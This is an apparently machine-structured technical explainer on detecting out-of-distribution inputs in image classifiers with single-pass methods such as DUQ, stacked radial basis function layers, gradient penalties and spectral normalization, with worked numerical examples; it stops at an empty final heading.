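# Detecting Novel Inputs in One Forward Pass with Feature-Space Kernels and Feature Covariance

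## Novel inputs, kinds of uncertainty and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the source of the model's training data. Classifiers need this check because they have no built-in way to reject an input. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* by Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The picture has no defect but belongs to a different task, and the network will still label it "cat" or "dog".

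The best-established detectors run several networks, or one network many times, and measure how much the outputs differ. Single-pass methods are intended to detect novel inputs comparably well with one run of one network with fixed weights. They measure how far the network's internal values for a new input lie from its internal values for the training data.

### From an image to a confident label

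An image classifier works in two stages. The first and much the larger is the feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The second is a single linear layer, which multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights and produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

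p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax denominator makes the probabilities of the training classes sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of −96 and −100, although the second pair might well come from an input that fits neither class.

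This alone does not force high confidence, since a network could spread the probability evenly over the classes for unfamiliar inputs. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the most common type of network becomes highly confident far from its training data. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on every logit changes linearly with α, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the probability of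 the top class tends to 1. The proof requires only the very weak condition that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. Dividing all logits by a constant "temperature", a standard remedy for overconfidence, only slows the rise in confidence.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues concede. Their measurements suggest that the problem occurs with images too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network gave its top class a mean probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on blurred noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs, but a user who saw a figure of 0.80 would have little reason to suspect that the picture showed a house number. The same paper also proves that class probabilities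 become nearly uniform far from the data in networks built from radial basis functions, whose outputs decay with distance from stored training points.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's uncertainty can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, if a handwritten digit could equally be a 4 or a 9, training on a million more digits would not settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. The cat-and-dog classifier's uncertainty about the bird is epistemic, because adding a few hundred labelled birds to the training set would resolve it.

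*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, gives a rough test for epistemic uncertainty at an input. This uncertainty should be high if the network has never seen an input like this one, and should drop once the input is added to the training set and the network is updated. The paper also shows why softmax probabilities are a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. On ambiguous digits, the spread of the probabilities over the classes was reliably high. On OOD images, which were pictures of clothing, the spread could be anywhere from low to high, and it varied from one trained network to another.

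Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For example, if a photograph is too dark to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is irreducible for a classifier that has only the photograph, but adding an infrared image may remove it.

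### What ensembles and dropout compute

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a recipe in which every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse. The ensemble classifies an input by averaging its members' softmax probabilities, and the paper recommends using five members. Training pushes the members towards the same outputs on familiar inputs but does not constrain their outputs elsewhere, so disagreement between them can be a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

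Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The method runs the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random selection of units off. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the weight settings that are plausible given the data. The choice of T seems to matter fairly little. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compares uncertainty estimates in two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant change with 50 or 500.

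Both methods yield a set of probability vectors p₁, …, p_M for one input, and a standard formula splits the uncertainty in such a set into two parts. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero bits when one class has all the probability and one bit for an even split between two classes. Write p̄ for the average of the M vectors. Then

H(p̄) = [average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)] + mutual information

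The left side is the total, or predictive, entropy. The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures how uncertain their individual predictions are. The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member to trust. It represents epistemic uncertainty.

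Two members and two classes are enough to see it work. All entropies below are in bits.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same average and the same total entropy, so they look identical if only the averaged prediction is used. In the first row, both members split the probability about evenly between two classes, as they might for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. In the second, each member is nearly certain of a different class, which points to missing knowledge. A familiar, easy input produces the third row, but so does a novel input when both members happen to make the same mistake, so low mutual information does not prove that an input is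 familiar. Small ensembles also limit mutual information, which can never exceed one bit with two members, however many classes there are. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey reports that the measure can underestimate epistemic uncertainty in problems with many classes.

With a single network (M = 1), the average prediction is that network's own prediction, so the mutual information is exactly zero for every input. A single-pass method therefore needs a signal for missing knowledge that does not depend on disagreement between predictions.

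### How to score a detector

Whatever its source, the signal is a novelty score, a number meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. The detector flags an input when its score reaches a threshold. To test the detector, researchers mix held-out inputs from the training source (in-distribution inputs) with inputs from another dataset (out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs) and treat detection as two-class classification. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) both label OOD inputs 1 and in-distribution inputs 0, which makes OOD the positive class. The true-positive rate is then the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that it flags.

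Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other over all possible thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the most common measure in the field. The AUROC equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose three in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. There are nine pairs with one input of each kind. The OOD inputs at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than two of the in-distribution inputs, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all three. The OOD input therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

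The second common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). It is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch at least 95% of OOD inputs. With only three OOD inputs, the detector must catch all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.4. The detector then also flags the in-distribution input that scored 0.6, which makes the FPR95 one in three.

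FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. If the in-distribution inputs are the positives, the detector must accept all three of them. It therefore accepts every input scoring up to 0.6, including the OOD inputs at 0.4 and 0.5, so the false positive rate on the same six scores becomes two in three. Swapping the classes does not change the AUROC, provided one also reverses the direction of the score, so AUROC is safer to compare between papers than FPR95.

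A detector with a high AUROC can still misclassify some inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it against Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The entropy of the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.97, but some items of clothing received very low entropy and some malformed digits received high entropy, so no threshold would have sorted every image correctly.

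### Near and far

How impressive an AUROC is depends on the pair of datasets. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size and style in a hundred other categories. A common far-OOD set is SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

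In experiments by Hein and colleagues, plain softmax confidence detected far inputs no better than near ones, although Valdenegro-Toro describes far-OOD inputs as very easy to detect. With low confidence as the sign of novelty, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.850 against SVHN, the far set, and 0.856 against CIFAR-100, the near set. Hein and colleagues then trained another network on batches that were half real images and half noise, with a penalty for confidence on the noise. Its AUROC was 0.978 against SVHN but 0.850 against CIFAR-100, no better than the ordinary network's. Training the network to be unsure about noise evidently helped it detect house numbers but not unfamiliar animals and vehicles. An average over near and far sets can hide this kind of failure.

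### Distance in place of disagreement

The best possible novelty score, as Paplhám and colleagues explain, is the input's density under the OOD source divided by its density under the training source. No other score catches more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. A detector in use cannot compute this ratio, because the OOD source is not known in advance. It can still use the training density, but a score based on that alone amounts to assuming that novel inputs are equally likely everywhere.

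Single-pass methods estimate that denominator, or a distance that plays the same role, in feature space instead of pixel space. The argument for treating the result as epistemic uncertainty rests on the definition that Mukhoti and colleagues use. An input unlike anything in the training set should have a feature vector far from those of the training inputs, where density is low. Once the input is added to the training set, its own feature vector is one of them, so the distance shrinks and the density rises. The estimated uncertainty therefore falls, as epistemic uncertainty should.

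To check this, they trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits. As the training set grew, the density at the feature vectors of test digits rose, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities stayed roughly the same. This is the expected pattern if low density reflects uncertainty that more data can reduce and entropy reflects uncertainty that it cannot. However, every digit came from the training source, so this modest check does not establish that a novel image would land in a sparse area.

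A detector of novel inputs has three parts: a feature extractor, a score and a threshold. If the extractor maps a novel input, such as a bird, to the same feature vector as a known class, such as a cat, no calculation on the features can recover the difference. This failure is called feature collapse. The score may be the distance to the centre of the nearest class, a distance that accounts for the covariance of the training features, a density, or the variance of a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data). Researchers can use AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs a threshold before it encounters any novel inputs.

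## Distance to class centres with a radial basis function

One of the simplest scores in feature space is the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class centre. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) based a classifier on this distance and called it deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). DUQ keeps the feature extractor of an ordinary network but replaces the softmax layer with a comparison between the feature vector and one stored centre per class. This comparison gives both the predicted class and the certainty.

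### From feature vector to kernel value

Write f(x) for the feature vector of an input x. For each class c, DUQ has a weight matrix W_c and a centre e_c, which is a list of n numbers. It multiplies the feature vector by the matrix and takes the mean squared difference between the result and the centre:

D_c = (1/n) ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖²

A radial basis function is a function that depends only on the distance from a centre. DUQ uses a bell-shaped one to turn D_c into a kernel value between 0 and 1:

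K_c = exp(−D_c / (2σ²))

The length scale σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its certainty. Subtracting it from one gives a novelty score.

With σ = 0.1, the denominator 2σ² is 0.02, so a mean squared distance of 0.001 gives a kernel value of exp(−0.05), or about 0.95. A distance of 0.01 gives 0.61, and a distance of 0.1 gives 0.007. Unlike softmax outputs, the kernel values for the different classes need not sum to one, so an input far from every centre can have a value near zero for all of them, indicating that it fits none of the classes.

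The class matrices let the model ignore different features for each class. For example, the matrix for trucks could discard colour while the matrix for frogs keeps it. However, the matrices require many weights. In the CIFAR-10 version of DUQ, feature vectors and centres both have 512 entries, so each matrix has about 262,000 weights. The ten matrices together have 2.6 million, compared with about 5,000 for a softmax layer. At the same sizes, ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand classes, would need 262 million.

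Dividing by n keeps the distance comparable between long and short centres. Some later versions omit both the division and the matrices. For example, *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, uses the plain squared distance between the feature vector and the centre in one of its baselines. If 512 entries have a mean squared difference of 0.001, their squared differences add up to 0.512. With a length scale of 0.1, the kernel value is then practically zero, compared with 0.95 when the sum is divided by n. A length scale from one version is therefore meaningless in the other, and a poor result for the simplified version is weak evidence against the original.

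### Choosing the length scale

Changing the length scale σ after training rescales the kernel values but does not reorder them, because the value always falls as the distance grows, so the AUROC stays the same. During training, σ determines how tightly the feature extractor must pack the examples of a class around their centre. At σ = 0.1, a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives a kernel value of 0.61. At σ = 1, the same distance gives 0.995, and moving the example closer can barely raise the value.

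van Amersfoort and colleagues choose σ without using any OOD data. They train networks with different length scales between 0 and 1 and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training source. The search led to 0.1 both on FashionMNIST, the set of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this value may not be the best one for detecting novel inputs.

Their toy problem shows how the procedure can fail on an easy task. The data are points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. The network gave a sensible map of certainty only with a length scale σ between about 0.05 and 0.5, but accuracy was the same whatever the length scale, so validation accuracy could not be used to choose it.

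### Why the older networks fell out of use

Radial basis function networks are much older than DUQ. Broomhead and Lowe formulated them in 1988, and they were popular in the 1990s. A typical network had a single hidden layer, in which each unit responded to inputs near its centre, followed by a linear output layer. Engineers usually trained it in stages, placing the centres with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, setting the widths from the distances between centres and data, and then fitting the output weights by regression. *Gradient-Based Training and Pruning of Radial Basis Function Networks* (2020) suggests that researchers preferred staged training because gradient descent on small networks ran into local minima.

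van Amersfoort and colleagues credit LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) with the first use of such distances in a convolutional network, the kind of network that became standard for images. That network, LeNet-5, read handwritten characters. As mlhub-pytorch's *LeNet-5 CNN* describes, each output unit measured the squared distance between 84 features and a fixed template of +1s and −1s, which drew the character on a 7-by-12 grid. Fixed templates cannot drift during training, but someone has to supply one for every class, and there is no obvious drawing for "truck" or "frog".

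Softmax soon displaced distance-based outputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues blame saturating gradients and unstable centres, which made the distance-based networks hard to train at scale. *Artificial Neural Networks for Photonic Applications* (2024) says instead that the networks were too nonlinear, did not reduce the dimension of their inputs, and relied on k-means rather than gradient descent. The last claim is too broad, since some researchers had proposed learning the centres and output weights together. DUQ largely avoids the dimension problem because a deep feature extractor compresses the image before DUQ measures any distance.

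The kernel saturates because its bell curve is almost flat far from a centre, so moving an example slightly closer barely changes its kernel value. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the kernel value and a target of 1. At σ = 0.1 and a mean squared distance of 0.5, the kernel value is about 10⁻¹¹. The gradient is then practically zero, so an example that starts far from its own centre stays there.

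### The two repairs

DUQ deals with saturation through its loss function. It treats a problem with C classes as C separate yes-or-no questions, one per class, and adds up the cross-entropy of the answers. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others,

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

For the correct class, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves D_c / (2σ²). This is proportional to the mean squared distance, so its slope with respect to that distance is constant. The other terms penalise closeness to the wrong centres. The table gives both penalties at σ = 0.1.

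| Mean squared distance | Kernel value | Loss if the class is correct | Loss if the class is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 5.00 | 0.007 |

Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the feature extractor and the class matrices but not the centres. DUQ instead updates each centre with an exponential moving average, a running average in which older values gradually lose weight. The technique comes from earlier work by van den Oord and colleagues on networks with discrete internal codes. After each small batch of training examples, DUQ updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c for each class:

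N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) × (number of class-c examples in the batch)

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of W_c f(x) over those examples)

e_c = m_c / N_c

The momentum γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. For example, if γ = 0.99, N_c = 10 and one coordinate of m_c is 5, that coordinate of the centre is 0.5. A batch with ten examples of the class, averaging 0.7 in that coordinate, leaves the count at 10 and raises the sum to 5.02. The centre moves to 0.502, one hundredth of the way towards the batch average. With only two examples and the same average, it would move to about 0.5004. The running count therefore makes a couple of unusual examples move a centre less than ten would.

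With the network's weights held fixed, each centre converges to the mean of its class, which van Amersfoort and colleagues say minimises the loss. The mean minimises only the part of the loss that comes from the class's own examples, since examples of other classes would push the centre further away. The update ignores this effect, which is a reasonable trade-off for stability.

The push still acts on the features, however, so training needs weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The loss term for a wrong class shrinks as the distance grows but never reaches zero, so the network can always lower the loss a little by moving the classes further apart. The centres are averages of the features, so they move outward too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that without weight decay the centres move further away with every batch and never settle. Weight decay penalises the large weights that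 produce this expansion, which lets training reach a stable point.

### Accuracy

With these repairs, DUQ classified about as well as softmax. On FashionMNIST, both averaged 92.4% accuracy over five runs. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and softmax 94.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who ran these experiments, describe this as the first time radial basis function networks achieved competitive accuracy.

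Those figures are for DUQ without its gradient penalty, an extra term that makes the output respond to changes in the input. The version they recommend for detecting novel inputs on CIFAR-10 includes the penalty and reached 93.2% accuracy. In an independent test, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) trained several single-pass methods on CIFAR-10 with the same larger feature extractor, ResNet-50. DUQ reached 86.0% and softmax 88.2%. The loss of one or two percentage points is modest, but DUQ matches softmax's accuracy only without the penalty.

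### Ambiguous inputs and continuous outputs

DUQ gives one number for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If half of the training digits that could be a 4 or a 9 are labelled 4 and the other half 9, the loss for such digits is lowest when both classes have a kernel value of 0.5. With σ = 0.1, that is a mean squared distance of about 0.014 from each centre. A novel image at the same distance from its nearest centre would also have a certainty of 0.5, although its uncertainty is epistemic.

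van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two overlapping clusters of points. DUQ was less certain in the overlap, as it should be, but they have no formal way to separate this from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The second-largest kernel value could offer a clue, since an ambiguous digit should be moderately close to two centres. However, a novel image may also land between two classes, so the clue is unreliable. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) names this inability to separate the two kinds as the method's main drawback. A kinder assessment comes from *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021), which compared methods on training sets of various sizes and rated DUQ's epistemic uncertainty as excellent.

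DUQ also works only for classification. Its loss needs a yes-or-no answer for each class, and a regression problem, such as predicting a patient's response to a drug, has no classes. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. The method they propose there replaces the class centres with a Gaussian process, which can predict continuous quantities.

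### Failures with many classes

Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to the class centres, whose moving averages become very noisy with only 600 examples per class.

This is plausible because, with more classes, the centres must be either noisier or more out of date. In a batch of 128 images, a CIFAR-10 class appears about 13 times and a CIFAR-100 class about 1.3 times. A momentum of 0.99 averages over roughly the last hundred batches, which contain about 1,300 examples per class for CIFAR-10 but only 130 for CIFAR-100. Raising the momentum to 0.999 brings CIFAR-100 back to about 1,300 examples per class, but the average then covers roughly the last thousand batches. That is more than two passes through the training set,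 so the average includes features from an earlier state of the network.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* reports the same failure but attributes it to the gradient penalty instead. Its first attempts to train DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a usable model. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, eventually led to a working model on both datasets. This suggests that the problem of noisy centres can be overcome. But the researchers also started from an already trained feature extractor and carefully balanced the length scale, momentum and learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the penalty as the cause.

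Even the working version varied widely between training runs. Over three runs on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a method that fits Gaussian densities to the features. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested 19 methods but left DUQ out of its ImageNet experiments because of memory and stability problems. The class matrices are a likely cause of the memory problem, since their number grows with the number of classes. DUQ has a good record on problems with ten classes, but settings that work will probably be hard to find for problems with hundreds.

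### Stacking radial basis function layers

DUQ uses radial basis functions only in its last step, after conventional layers. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, stack several radial basis function layers and train all of them, including the centres, by gradient descent. Each layer measures how close its input is to each of a set of centres and outputs a sum of learned vectors weighted by closeness. An input far from every centre should produce a vector of zeros, which the following layers can pass on as a sign of novelty. As in DUQ, the last layer has one centre per class and a separate yes-or-no loss for each class.

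Simple stacking does not work, because the network learns to place centres near the examples of every class but one. Examples of the remaining class are far from all these centres, so they become zero vectors, and the last layer recognises them with a centre at zero. The network still classifies the training classes well, but novel inputs also become zero vectors, so it assigns them to the remaining class with high confidence.

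Khanna and colleagues block the shortcut with what they call a depression mechanism. Each layer passes on a number, the depression value, which starts at 1 and falls when an input is far from all of that layer's centres:

depression = (largest closeness in this layer) × min(previous depression × 1.05, 1)

The network multiplies the closeness values in the next layer by the previous depression value, with the same small allowance for recovery. Once that depression value is near zero, the outputs of all later layers are near zero too, so a centre at zero can no longer raise the output for the left-out class.

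The network learned to bypass this mechanism during training by making at least one centre in each layer extremely wide. Every input then counted as close to that centre, so the depression value never fell. Khanna and colleagues therefore lowered the peak of a centre as it widens, much as a normal distribution becomes lower when it spreads out. The repeated multiplication also makes gradients vanish in deep stacks.

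On its own, a four-layer network of this kind classified more than 97.5% of MNIST test digits correctly and detected clothing images with an AUROC of 0.95. It has no convolutions, which limits what it can learn from photographs, so for harder datasets Khanna and colleagues placed the layers on top of large pretrained feature extractors and left the extractors' weights unchanged. The table shows the AUROC against near-OOD inputs with features from one of these extractors, DINOv2. The other methods in the table are the largest softmax probability and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the covariance of the features.

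| Training data | Largest softmax probability | Stacked radial basis functions | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 | 0.892 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.791 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.678 | 0.788 | 0.838 |

The stacked layers detected both near and far novel inputs better than the softmax probability in every comparison that Khanna and colleagues made on the same features. They did worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance in 14 of 16 comparisons across two extractors, and their advantage in one of the other two was negligible. That distance needs only means and covariances from the training features and no specially trained layers, so the case for stacking is weak if detection is the only aim. The stacked layers also classified CIFAR-100 images two to three percentage points less accurately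 than a conventional output layer.

The choice of extractor mattered more than the choice between these two scores. On CIFAR-10, replacing a ResNet-18 with DINOv2 raised the near-OOD AUROC of the stacked layers from 0.889 to 0.960. But the layers after the extractor can still lose information. Khanna and colleagues trained between one and four layers on fixed features from another pretrained extractor, CLIP. Detection improved slightly as they added radial basis function layers but worsened as they added conventional ReLU layers, possibly because the ReLU layers mapped novel inputs increasingly close to the training classes.

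## Feature collapse and the constraints used against it

The ReLU layers that worsened detection for Khanna and colleagues may have caused feature collapse, in which novel inputs receive the same feature vectors as training data. Most single-pass methods try to prevent collapse with a constraint that keeps different inputs apart in feature space. However, the constraint's mathematical guarantee does not cover the networks researchers use for images, and experimental results differ on how much the constraint helps.

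### Why training for accuracy discards information

In the paper that introduced DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate feature collapse with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The most accurate classifier uses only x₁, so a network can drop x₂ without losing accuracy. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but a network that has dropped x₂ gives it the same feature vector as the ordinary input (1, 0).

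Whether a detector should flag this input depends on what x₂ means. A value of 1000 deserves attention if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the network should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them which case applies. A constraint that forces the network to keep x₂ helps in the medical case, but in the other it uses capacity on an irrelevant input and may reduce accuracy.

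Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, describe the same conflict in terms of information. On their account, an ideal classifier's features keep all the input's information about the label and as little else as possible. Preserving distances between inputs therefore helps learning only when those distances carry information about the label, and otherwise works against it. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, spectral normalization, the most common form of the constraint, raised accuracy when they removed training images at random or unbalanced only a few classes, but lowered it significantly when they unbalanced many.

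### How deep kernel learning rewards collapse

Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on top of a feature extractor and trains the two together. In their 2021 paper on the subject, van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that its training objective actively encourages collapse. For N training examples with target values y, the objective is

log p(y) = −½ log|C| − ½ yᵀC⁻¹y + constant

Here C is the N-by-N matrix of covariances between the examples. The model computes it from the distances between their feature vectors and adds a noise term. The second term measures how well the model fits the targets. If the model can also learn the overall scale of C, this term equals −N/2 at the optimum, whatever the features are, so the model can then raise the objective only by shrinking the determinant |C|. The determinant of the noise-free matrix is zero when two examples have the same feature vector,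 so the objective can grow without limit as the noise term approaches zero.

The effect appears with just two examples, each with a variance of 1 and no noise. If their covariance is k, the determinant is 1 − k². Moving the feature vectors closer together might raise k from 0.5 to 0.99, which cuts the determinant from 0.75 to 0.02. If both targets are 1, the objective (without its constant) rises from −0.52 to 1.46. If the targets are 1 and −1, it falls from −1.86 to −98, because the model can no longer fit both. Merging examples therefore increases the objective when they share a target and sharply reduces it when they do not.

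This argument is about training examples, so it does not prove that novel inputs land on the same feature vectors. Van Amersfoort and colleagues rely on a demonstration for that claim, using two clusters of points in the plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, so a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes. A constrained network roughly kept the points' relative positions. They also note that a real network's limited capacity stops the objective from growing to infinity.

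### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

The usual remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which ties distances between feature vectors to distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the feature extractor f must satisfy

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound makes the features smooth, so that a little noise cannot move a familiar image far from its class. The lower bound makes them sensitive and is the part that rules out collapse. In the two-number problem, a network that outputs only x₁ satisfies the upper bound with L₂ = 1 but violates the lower bound for every positive L₁. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1000 apart, and their features are identical.

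### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ seeks sensitivity by adding a penalty to its loss. With K_c for the kernel value of class c, the penalty is

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ is the rate at which the sum of the kernel values changes as each pixel changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided because it is positive when the squared length of the gradient is either above or below 1.

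A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), penalises only steep gradients. A network that gives the same output for every input has a gradient of zero, so its penalty is zero under the one-sided version and λ under the two-sided one. On the two interlocking crescents, DUQ with the one-sided penalty was no better than DUQ without a penalty. Both models assigned high certainty to regions well outside the training data.

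van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the two-sided version works "speculative", because collapse still seems mathematically possible. The penalty applies to the slope of a single number, which changes in only one direction around any given input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the penalty leaves 3,071 independent directions in which the features could ignore every change. In the two-number problem, the output x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so a penalty of this form would be zero although the output ignores x₂ completely.

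The penalty stops training examples from collapsing completely onto their class centres because the kernel's bell curve is flat at its peak. An example that sits exactly on its class centre, far from all other centres, has a gradient of almost zero and so incurs nearly the full penalty. However, the penalty does not determine which differences between inputs the features preserve.

A penalty on the feature vector itself would be closer to the bi-Lipschitz constraint. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried this, but the exact calculation took a lot of computation, and a faster random estimate gave inconsistent results. Even the penalty they kept increased the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set from 27 seconds to 103.

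The weight λ is also hard to choose, because accuracy tends to fall as λ grows. For FashionMNIST, λ was chosen by testing detection on a third dataset. The choice for CIFAR-10 used no novel data. It was the value at which the model's certainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out training images.

### Spectral normalization with residual connections

Spectral normalization limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. During training, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen coefficient c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm. With c = 0.9, for example, it multiplies a matrix with a norm of 3 by 0.3. A ReLU never increases distances, so the layer as a whole multiplies them by at most c.

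This gives only an upper bound, which a constant function would also satisfy. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g stands for the block's trainable layers. Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor a, with a < 1. For two inputs a distance D apart, g(x) and g(x′) are at most aD apart. Adding g can therefore lengthen or shorten the original distance by at most aD:

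(1 − a) D ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a) D

In a chain of L such blocks, the factors multiply, so the bounds become (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to justify SNGP, which combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process layer.

The lower bound is correct but can be too small to be useful. With a = 0.9 and ten blocks, it is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, while the upper bound is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. Two inputs a distance of 1 apart could have features about 613 apart, or so close together that the difference might be lost in 32-bit arithmetic. With a = 0.1, the bounds tighten to about 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can do little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues warn that a strict limit pushes the network towards copying and makes it generalise worse.

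The lower bound of 1 − a for a single block cannot be improved. If g(x) = −0.9x, then a = 0.9 and the block outputs 0.1x, which shrinks every distance to exactly 1 − a of its original length. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly gives the lower bound as 1/(1 + a), which would be 0.53 in this case.

### Why the guarantee fails for image networks

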